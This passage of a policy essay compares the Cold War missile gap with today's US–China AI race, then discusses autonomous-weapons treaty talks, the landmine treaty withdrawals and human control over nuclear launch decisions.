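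The panel wanted to raise the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and fallout shelters and other protection for civilians would cost another $25 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

The panel admitted that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but some of its advice made sense anyway. Bombers spread over more airfields and able to take off within minutes of a warning would be harder to destroy, however many missiles the Soviets had. The case for 600 ICBMs was weaker, because the panel justified the increase as a way to match a Soviet force it could only guess at.

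### Forecasts and launchers

In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that stayed secret until 2011, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact. They also had stronger evidence, because Soviet engineers kept testing the SS-6, their first ICBM, which made wide deployment seem likely. But the SS-6 was hard to handle, needed enormous support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long. The Americans did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

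The table shows how the forecasts changed. Its figures come from Parkinson and Potter and from two 1961 documents: the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* and the intelligence agencies' joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department later published.

| Date of forecast | Source | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
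|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
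| **Actual number** | | **4** | **91** |

Even the Army and Navy's forecast of August 1960 predicted more than 12 times as many Soviet ICBMs as there were the following summer. The 80 American ICBMs already planned would have outnumbered the Soviet force by 20 to one in mid-1961 and nearly equalled it two years later.

Part of the dispute was about whether to forecast how many missiles the Soviets could build or how many they intended to build. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, said the following January that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated Soviet intentions instead of capacity. Senators suspected the administration of changing the method to get a more comforting answer. But intentions were the better basis for a forecast, since the Soviet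 Union could have built many more SS-6 missiles and chose not to.

By April 1960 American analysts had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites. They could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of such an effort. Air Force officers replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Nobody could disprove this, because the U-2 spy plane had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

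On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended U-2 flights over Soviet territory. The first usable satellite photographs came that August, and by the summer of 1961 better ones had revealed two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. In September, over the Air Force's dissent, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, too few to do much damage to American nuclear forces.

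### Who gained from the high numbers

The Air Force, which operated both the bombers and the American ICBMs, had an interest in a large Soviet threat. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and write that the footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy had less to gain from a missile scare, and their forecasts were the lowest.

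The missile gap also helped Democrats who wanted the presidency in 1960. John F. Kennedy had complained that "we are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union", a line quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the still common claim that officials withheld the real numbers from Kennedy until he became president.

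Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in the gap too, because it made his country look stronger than it was. The bluff also gave American politicians a reason to build more missiles. Historians often cite the Soviet Union's real inferiority in ICBMs as one of his reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, the American government underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so that the gap lasted. Americans remembered the gap, however, and came to assume that their government always exaggerated Soviet strength. The table gives Wohlstetter some support, since the number of Soviet launchers rose from 4 to 91 in two years. The Soviet Union intended to build a large missile force, and the forecasters were wrong mainly about when. A government that had held back in 1960 would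 have been safe for the time being, but it would have needed to keep watching Soviet deployments.

### How far behind is China?

Anyone can test the AI models that Chinese companies release, which Washington could not do with Soviet missiles in 1959. The usual measure of China's lag behind the United States is the number of months between an American model first reaching a given score on a test and a Chinese model doing the same. If the American model scored 80% in January and the Chinese one in July, the lag on that test is six months.

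In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper arguing for a larger American lead. It puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. A year earlier, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models before the end of 2025. If Anthropic is right, that prediction was premature, though it was much closer to the truth than the missile forecasts.

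The estimated gap in months depends on the test used and on which models each side releases, and developers can raise a score by training on similar questions. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* that China has models outsiders cannot see, so the real gap may be smaller or larger. American companies hold models back too, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The gap in months can also stay constant while the difference in ability grows. If models start improving twice as fast, a six-month lag represents twice the difference in ability.

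Computing power, or compute, is easier to count, and here the American lead is much larger. The figures vary because they measure different things.

| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in each country at the end of 2025 | 14.3 million in the US, 4.6 million in China | CSIS |
| Total computing power for AI | About 9 to 1 in favour of the US | Parrack |
| Huawei's output of computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Anthropic |
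| American advantage if the US tightens its export controls | About 11 to 1 | Anthropic |

The first row comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The row understates the American advantage, because American chips are also more powerful. But the paper argues that the relevant comparison is whether each country has enough chips in one place for at least one company to train a leading model, rather than how many it has in total. China could therefore keep up despite having far fewer chips if it concentrated them. Parrack treats this as a serious objection to the case for pacing, since China might pool its computing power when the United States could not.

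Chinese companies have also found ways around the shortage. Anthropic describes chip smuggling and Chinese companies that train models in data centres in Southeast Asia. In one smuggling case it cites, prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Kyle Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, says Chinese laboratories work hard on efficiency because they are short of both chips and money.

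### Each side thinks it is behind

A good AI model does not by itself give a country a good military. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), often heard in Washington that China was catching up or even pulling ahead in military AI, and cared less about the risks. Nobody gave him convincing evidence, so he looked at what Chinese defence experts were telling each other. He explains what he found in a podcast interview, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024).

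Bresnick searched a Chinese database for articles about AI and warfare published from 2020 to 2022. He found about 250, narrowed them to about 130, and read those in full. Most came from journals run by the Chinese armed forces, universities linked to them, or state-owned defence companies. He recorded the technical problems the authors described in six areas: data, sensors, technical standards, testing, network security and communications.

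China's army has problems with data partly because the country has not fought a war for about 40 years. It trains AI on data from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of real battles. Some units still keep records on paper, and branches of the armed forces share little data with each other. Writers in China's military journals also worried that soldiers would not trust AI systems, that enemies might hack them, and that an unreliable system could cause an accident that led to escalation. Their concerns contradict the claim that China ignores the risks, at least as it applies to these writers.

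Many of the authors hoped AI would eventually let China overtake the United States. But they thought China was currently behind, and some thought the gap was growing. Bresnick noticed that this was the reverse of what he heard in Washington. He also found American estimates inflated. An unsourced figure of $100 billion a year for Chinese spending on AI had circulated in Washington, but his colleagues at CSET put the real number closer to $10 billion.

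His evidence has limits. The articles are at least four years old, and Chinese experts who want bigger budgets have a reason to stress how far behind China is, just as the US Air Force had a reason to find Soviet missiles. CSET's more recent *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), which Bresnick wrote with two colleagues, describes a faster effort to bring AI into China's armed forces. A related CSET report studied thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are good evidence of what the military wants, but they do not show whether it got working systems.

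Chinese experts are still worried about falling behind. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. China has about 620 nuclear warheads and relies on enough of them surviving a first strike to hit back. Military researchers fear that AI will help American forces find and destroy the missiles that carry them. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

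The Gaither panel had the same fear about American bombers in 1957. A Chinese general could use these studies to argue that restricting military AI would be more dangerous than deploying it, and could cite American deployments as proof. China is already testing AI that would help its missiles evade defences, and an American official who learned of those tests could make the same argument.

### Distillation

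Deploying a model can also help a rival directly through distillation, in which developers send a stronger model many questions, collect its answers and train their own model to give similar ones. They don't need the stronger model's code or internal settings. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can also distill a competitor's.

Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and says this gives them nearly the same capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that if an adversary can learn from the publicly available models on which the Pentagon's systems are built, it does not have to break into the systems themselves.

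This is a problem for the inaction argument, which depends on deployment making a harmful rival lead less likely. If the rival can also learn from a released model, the release does less to protect the country that made it. Rivals probably learn most from a model that millions of people can question and least from one that an army runs on a closed network. A good reason for the Pentagon to use a model therefore doesn't always justify its maker selling access to everyone.

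However, a laboratory still needs a good deal of its own computing power to distill a model, and copying the leader is a better way to stay close than to get ahead. Anthropic also credits talented researchers and foreign chips for China's progress, so it is hard to say how much comes from distillation. Companies can look for suspicious accounts, and Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such harvesting is illegal. If those measures worked, releasing a model would help rivals less.

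### What a lead is worth

Thiessen and Chris Brose of Anduril claim that a lost lead in AI, unlike one in missiles, may be permanent. Anyone who cites the missile gap has to answer this claim, because if they are right, waiting for certainty could be a fatal mistake, and it is better to accept an occasional false alarm.

So far Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals could never catch up with a leader. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips and distillation, and thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off both. It also expects the leader's advantage to grow as AI does more of the research. If it does, the United States should pull ahead, because it has the most computing power. Brose's warning would then apply mainly to an America that slowed down for a long time or let its advantage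 in chips disappear, and China would have more immediate reason to worry.

Anthropic's paper describes a continuing contest with no finish line, unlike Brose's idea of a final defeat, and gives other reasons for wanting democracies to lead. The Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and better systems could let it repress people on a scale that once required huge numbers of human enforcers. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the government could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety testing, and that a comfortable lead would leave them time to be careful. This argument supports getting ahead, but it also implies that the leader should use some of its lead to slow down.

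Others doubt that a few months matter so much. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misjudge what China can do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he writes that an essay on pacing by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leaves the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination, and why it should outweigh factories, energy, engineers, allies and logistics.

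Part of this disagreement is about how fast armed forces can use a new model. Anthropic says a government could field a new capability for targeting, hacking or controlling swarms within weeks. The Cipher Brief article says that armed forces take years to absorb AI and gain a battlefield advantage, and that a lead of a few months is therefore militarily meaningless. The speed probably depends on the use. Hackers can almost immediately start using a model that finds software flaws, but a navy that wants autonomous ships has to build them, train crews to work with them and change its tactics. A short lead is therefore more dangerous in hacking than in most other kinds of warfare.

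Even a large lead in AI might bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the future of warfare* compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which strengthened countries partly by making them richer. The speaker says it is not yet clear whether national security improves in step with how advanced a country's AI is.

The people who warn about China also have interests at stake, as the Air Force did. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* in January 2025, addressed to the new president with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Anthropic recommends export controls that would hurt its Chinese competitors. These interests are a good reason to check their figures, but low estimates can come from interested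 parties too. During the missile gap debate in 1960, the Army and Navy gave lower estimates that were closer to the truth, and they were also protecting their budgets.

Vagle's comparison works better for forecasts than for the current competition. China's best models exist and outsiders can test them, whereas most of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared in 1960 did not exist. The claim that China would soon take the lead if the United States slowed down is more like the old missile forecasts, because it depends on guesses about what China could do, what it intends, and what the United States would notice in time. Satellite photographs will not settle these questions as neatly as they settled the missile gap in 1961, although large data centres are easier to find than secret software.

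### An arms race or a race to cut corners

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that the competition over AI is not an arms race, though people on both sides of the debate call it one. He uses Michael Wallace's definition, under which rivals are in an arms race only when their military spending grows by more than 10% a year, compared with a usual 4 or 5%. One estimate put American defence research on AI at about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. AI also has many civilian uses, so much of the competition is not about weapons.

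The spending figures are old, and the label "arms race" may fit better now, but Scharre's larger point does not depend on those figures. He thinks countries competing in AI can harm themselves even without an arms race, because each may deploy systems before testing them properly. An army that wrongly thinks it is behind will feel the same pressure to hurry as one that really is.

Armed forces already accept a good deal of danger from new equipment. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a helicopter or an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people in April 2000. No foreign rival was about to field a better Osprey, and a programme that faced such a rival might cut even more tests.

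He also worries about speed in battle. If one side lets machines make decisions because they are faster, its opponent may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both could end up with less control over a war and no advantage over each other. Stock exchanges face a similar problem with automated trading, and regulators make them halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can do that for two armies, so they would have to agree on limits themselves.

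The Soviet Union, which was actually behind in the missile competition, had a disaster of this kind in October 1960. It was preparing the first test of the SS-7, the smaller missile meant to replace the SS-6, when the missile exploded at Tyuratam. According to the CIA's sources, the explosion killed or injured hundreds of people. Later accounts describe engineers hurrying to repair a rocket that was already fueled. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, though Moscow Radio announced that he had died in an air crash.

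## Two proposed limits: a ban on autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear launch

Rival governments could agree to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The United States and Russia oppose such a ban. Governments could also promise that only people will decide to launch nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain, France and China have each done in some form.

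In 2021 an American commission recommended, in the same chapter of its final report, rejecting a ban on autonomous weapons and promising to keep nuclear launch under human control. Nobody has a good way to check compliance with either limit, so the risk of cheating can't be the only reason governments accept one and refuse the other.

### The American case against a ban

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on how the United States could keep its technological advantage. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, noticed that its final report had a Cold War character, with AI in place of nuclear missiles and China in place of the Soviet Union.

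The first objection to a ban in the commission's chapter on these weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), is that they are hard to define. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. A loose one could cover weapons the United States already relied on, such as the Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980 and can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself.

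Verification looked even harder. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't. To tell them apart, foreign inspectors would have to read the software at short notice. The commission thought no government would agree to this because the code could reveal how to defeat the weapon. An army could also change the software after the inspectors left.

The commission's third objection was that promises from Russia and China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. As evidence, the commission cited poorly performing robotic vehicles that Russia had sent to Syria, and the Blowfish A3, a Chinese drone whose maker advertised it as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. These examples show that both countries want such weapons, but they are weak evidence that either would break a treaty it had signed.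 The Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is better evidence.

The commission also argued that good autonomous weapons could save civilians. It cited a study by Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, which found that about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan began with a misidentified target. Software that recognises targets more reliably could prevent some of those incidents. The commission warned that if a rule forced soldiers to approve every step of an attack, commanders might turn to unguided weapons and kill more bystanders.

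### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The commission was confident that the United States would use autonomous weapons responsibly, largely because of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does.

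Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before developers can start formal work on it, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. Lawyers check it against the laws of war. Engineers must test it in realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and test it again if its behaviour changes.

Homing missiles are exempt from the senior review because a person chooses the target. Supervised systems like Phalanx that protect a ship or base from sudden attack are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Pentagon officials who believed the US was losing to China would have an obvious reason to ask for waivers, so this safeguard is probably weakest in the situation the inaction argument is about.

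In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The commission's confidence in American safeguards therefore depended on a policy that a later president could rewrite without asking Congress or any ally.

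### Replies to the commission

Lewis's figure from Afghanistan shows how much room there is for improvement, but not that autonomous weapons would bring it. The commission cited no trial in which such a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions. Much of the benefit might come without autonomy, for example from software that warns a pilot that a suspected military lorry looks like a school bus and leaves the decision to the pilot. A mistake in an autonomous weapon may also recur in every copy of it.

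The commission's argument is stronger where no person can supervise the weapon. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, as happens constantly in Ukraine, the drone either guides itself or fails, and the commander of a failed drone may fire artillery at the area instead. A comparison of civilian deaths with and without autonomous weapons should include the deaths from that artillery.

The objection about definitions is strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a narrower ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the targets, location and duration of use. Phalanx would remain legal because it shoots at missiles. The commission itself was open to limits on specific technologies if governments could verify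 compliance.

A narrower ban would still be hard to verify, since engineers who have taught a drone to recognise tanks can teach it to recognise soldiers. But governments have accepted at least one ban of this kind without inspections, the 1995 prohibition on lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and armies have largely kept to it. They gave up little, however, because they could still use lasers to guide bombs and dazzle enemy sensors. Armies would find it much harder to give up a cheap drone that hunts infantry by itself.

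Critics also argue that the United States has more to lose than to gain if these weapons spread. In a 2015 open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, AI researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials and armies could mass-produce them cheaply. Matthew Meselson had made a similar argument to the Nixon administration about germ weapons.

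The commission also worried about this, and expected makeshift weapons made from commercial parts to be especially hard to control. A treaty could do little to stop a terrorist with a hobby drone and free software, but it could do more to restrain arms companies, which build weapons in large numbers and export them.

China's position gives the commission some support. In 2018 Chinese diplomats said they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But they defined these weapons so narrowly, as machines that attacked indiscriminately and could not be switched off, that hardly any army would want to build one. China could therefore sign such a ban and continue almost everything it was already doing.

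### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments have added protocols on particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called that draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 did a year later.

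The experts finished in September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards on the last day. One would have required people to review targets chosen by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also draws on the *Washington Post* investigation. InternetUA adds that the two delegations proposed changes for about 15 hours and cut a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably. Each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller countries could not keep up.

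The Pentagon's own directive already requires reliable weapons and some human judgement, so the United States would have had to change fairly little to meet those parts of the UN text. By helping to remove them, American diplomats also freed Russia from them. The commission had complained that a treaty would burden law-abiding countries more than their rivals, but these provisions would have extended to Russia standards the United States said it already followed. American officials may have wanted to keep the freedom to change those standards later, which a treaty would have restricted.

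Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of formal negotiations in 2027 to produce a new protocol on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, suggested a slower schedule that would end in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

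The United States mostly preferred to let each country set its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). France, Germany and Italy were among 50 countries that wanted a firm mandate to negotiate. In 2021 the commission had warned that a ban could divide American allies, and noted that no country with an American defence treaty supported one. By 2026 the allies were dividing even without a ban, with the United States on the same side as Russia.

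Governments met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The talks ran through Friday night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) says supporters weakened the text to try to win over those two countries. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they had been removed by half past three.

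The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, so they can start drafting rules. They have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and the United States or Russia can still veto the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she conceded that people could view it less favorably. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

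The commission had predicted that Russia would treat a ban as an empty promise. Russia's resistance in Geneva suggests instead that it expects binding rules to harm its interests, perhaps only through embarrassment or pressure from the countries that buy its weapons. A government that planned to sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, would have little reason to argue all night over a verb. The resistance also shows that the first premise of the inaction argument, that rivals will advance regardless, is right about Russia for now.

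### Leaving the landmine treaty

Supporters of a ban could write a treaty without the United States and Russia, as other governments did with landmines. In 1996, talks under the same Geneva convention produced only modest restrictions on anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to ban them completely. More than 160 countries eventually joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

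An anti-personnel mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it kills. The treaty therefore offers some evidence about what happens when countries give up such a weapon and a dangerous neighbour keeps it.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, and in April Finland announced that it planned to leave too. All five border Russia. They said the threat from Russia had grown and their armies needed more freedom in how they defended their territory. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

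Russia had never promised to give up mines, so it had not broken the treaty. But after it attacked Ukraine in 2022, an invasion of the five countries seemed more likely. The war also gave fresh evidence that mines work, because dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. The five governments therefore had better evidence than most people who make the inaction argument, both that the danger was real and that the weapon they wanted back was useful.

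Opponents pointed out that mines stay in the ground after wars end. Civilians made up more than 80% of the recorded casualties of mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Armies could also lawfully use anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by hand. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use mines again.

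It is too early to say whether the mines will deter Russia or how carefully the five armies will use them, but the withdrawals show that a country can give up a weapon and later change its mind. The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, unless it is at war. Ukraine was at war, so in 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which several members said it had no right to do. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now has to replace them.

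That is expensive, but mines are simple to make. A country that gave up autonomous drones would find it harder to catch up, because it would need software, battlefield data and trained troops. A treaty could reduce this problem by allowing research to continue, just as Nixon kept defensive work on biological weapons.

Mines also do little to worsen the security dilemma. A minefield in Lithuania cannot be used to attack Moscow, so Russia has no good reason to feel threatened by it. Autonomous drones are more threatening because those that can stop an invasion can usually also help carry one out.

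### An American "dead hand"

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published the essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They feared that stealthy cruise missiles and very fast new weapons would leave a president too little time to respond to a nuclear attack. An enemy who noticed this might hope to destroy the American leadership before anyone could order retaliation. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had approved in advance.

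Lowther and McGiffin thought that keeping the old, slower system could be the more dangerous choice, which is the inaction argument applied to nuclear launch. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, disagreed. He wanted AI in nearly every part of the armed forces, but when asked about the essay that September, he said nuclear command and control was the exception.

The name "dead hand" comes from the Soviet Union, which put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand*. Soviet leaders could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below.

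According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered making the Russian nuclear launch system fully automatic but rejected the idea. The officers in the bunker still had to act, although they might have had only minutes and no way to ask anyone what had happened. On this account, the commission's description of the system as automating launch authorisation is too strong.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch at the first alarm and could wait to see whether an attack was real. This is a serious argument for some automation, but it works only if the system does nothing until bombs have gone off, whereas Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system fast enough to respond to an attack on its way.

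The Soviet Union had come close to such a mistake two years earlier. On 26 September 1983 its satellite warning system showed five American missiles heading towards it. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed that a real attack would involve many more missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it.

### Promises about nuclear launch

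The commission wanted the United States to state publicly that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It admitted that nobody could verify these statements. Several governments have since made them.

| Date | Who made the commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
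| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for all such actions when the president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The November 2024 statement came from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru. It was the first time China had joined the United States in making this commitment, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Western promises of 2022 also cover actions critical to "informing" that decision, which could include analysing signs of an attack. The difference matters because a president with ten minutes to decide may depend entirely on what a machine reports.

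Governments have done little since then to turn the promises into detailed rules. In December 2024 the US Congress set a policy that AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Russia has not joined the Western commitments or made an equivalent one with the United States.

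None of these promises includes inspections. Launch software is among the most secret things a nuclear state owns, and Western experts heard about Perimeter only in the early 1990s, years after it entered service. The commission suggested that future weapons might keep records that nobody could forge, which inspectors could sample if they suspected a violation. It proposed this for AI weapons in general, and no nuclear state has agreed to anything similar for its launch systems.

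### Why one limit costs less than the other

An army can gain a lot from autonomous weapons. One operator can supervise many of them, they can keep working when the enemy jams their radios, and they can react faster than people. A country that gave them up while its enemy did not could lose battles. The gain from automating a nuclear launch is much smaller, at least for the United States. About half of its deployed warheads are on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, and their crews can retaliate hours or days after an attack. The 2019 proposal came from a fear that the president might die before giving an order. The United States can address that by protecting its chain of command instead of letting a computer decide.

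The harm from a mistake differs even more. An autonomous drone that misreads a scene can kill a busload of civilians, and several such mistakes during a crisis could start a war. A false alarm in an automated launch system could lead to the destruction of whole cities within an hour. Armies can learn from thousands of drone strikes, but every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union turned out to be false. Engineers would therefore have to train a launch system on simulations, and nobody could be sure that it would recognise a real attack.

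Autonomous weapons might pass the formula test in the first section, especially for a country that expects an invasion and counts mainly its own losses. Automated nuclear launch would fail it for the United States, because it would barely reduce the danger from Russia or China and would add some risk of accidental nuclear war.

Human control of nuclear launch may be even harder to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, so ease of verification probably doesn't explain why governments accepted it. Investigators can at least examine the wreckage of a drone, although this may not show whether a person approved its last attack. The United States gives up little by keeping humans in control of its nuclear launches, because it does not need to know whether Russia is doing the same. If Russia secretly automated its launches, Americans would be in more danger from a Russian mistake, and the United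 States would only add to that danger by automating its own.

The commission called the nuclear case "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but then argued that countries would have less reason to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. That describes a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma a country would do better to build them even if it were confident that others were not. Even a stag hunt overstates the problem for a country with well-hidden submarines, which does better to keep people in charge whatever the other side does.

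A country with a small or vulnerable arsenal may see automatic retaliation as the only way to deter a first strike if it expects such a strike to destroy its leaders and most of its missiles. North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system, though the law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it. The commission also recognised that some leaders may trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. An agreement would probably not remove this motive for automation.

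China's arsenal is much larger than North Korea's, but its military researchers worry that American AI will help find Chinese missiles. The more they believe this, the harder it will be for China to keep the promise it made in Lima. The United States could make that easier by limiting its use of AI to hunt for Chinese missiles, but it would give up something of real military value.

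## Ukraine's use of self-guiding drones

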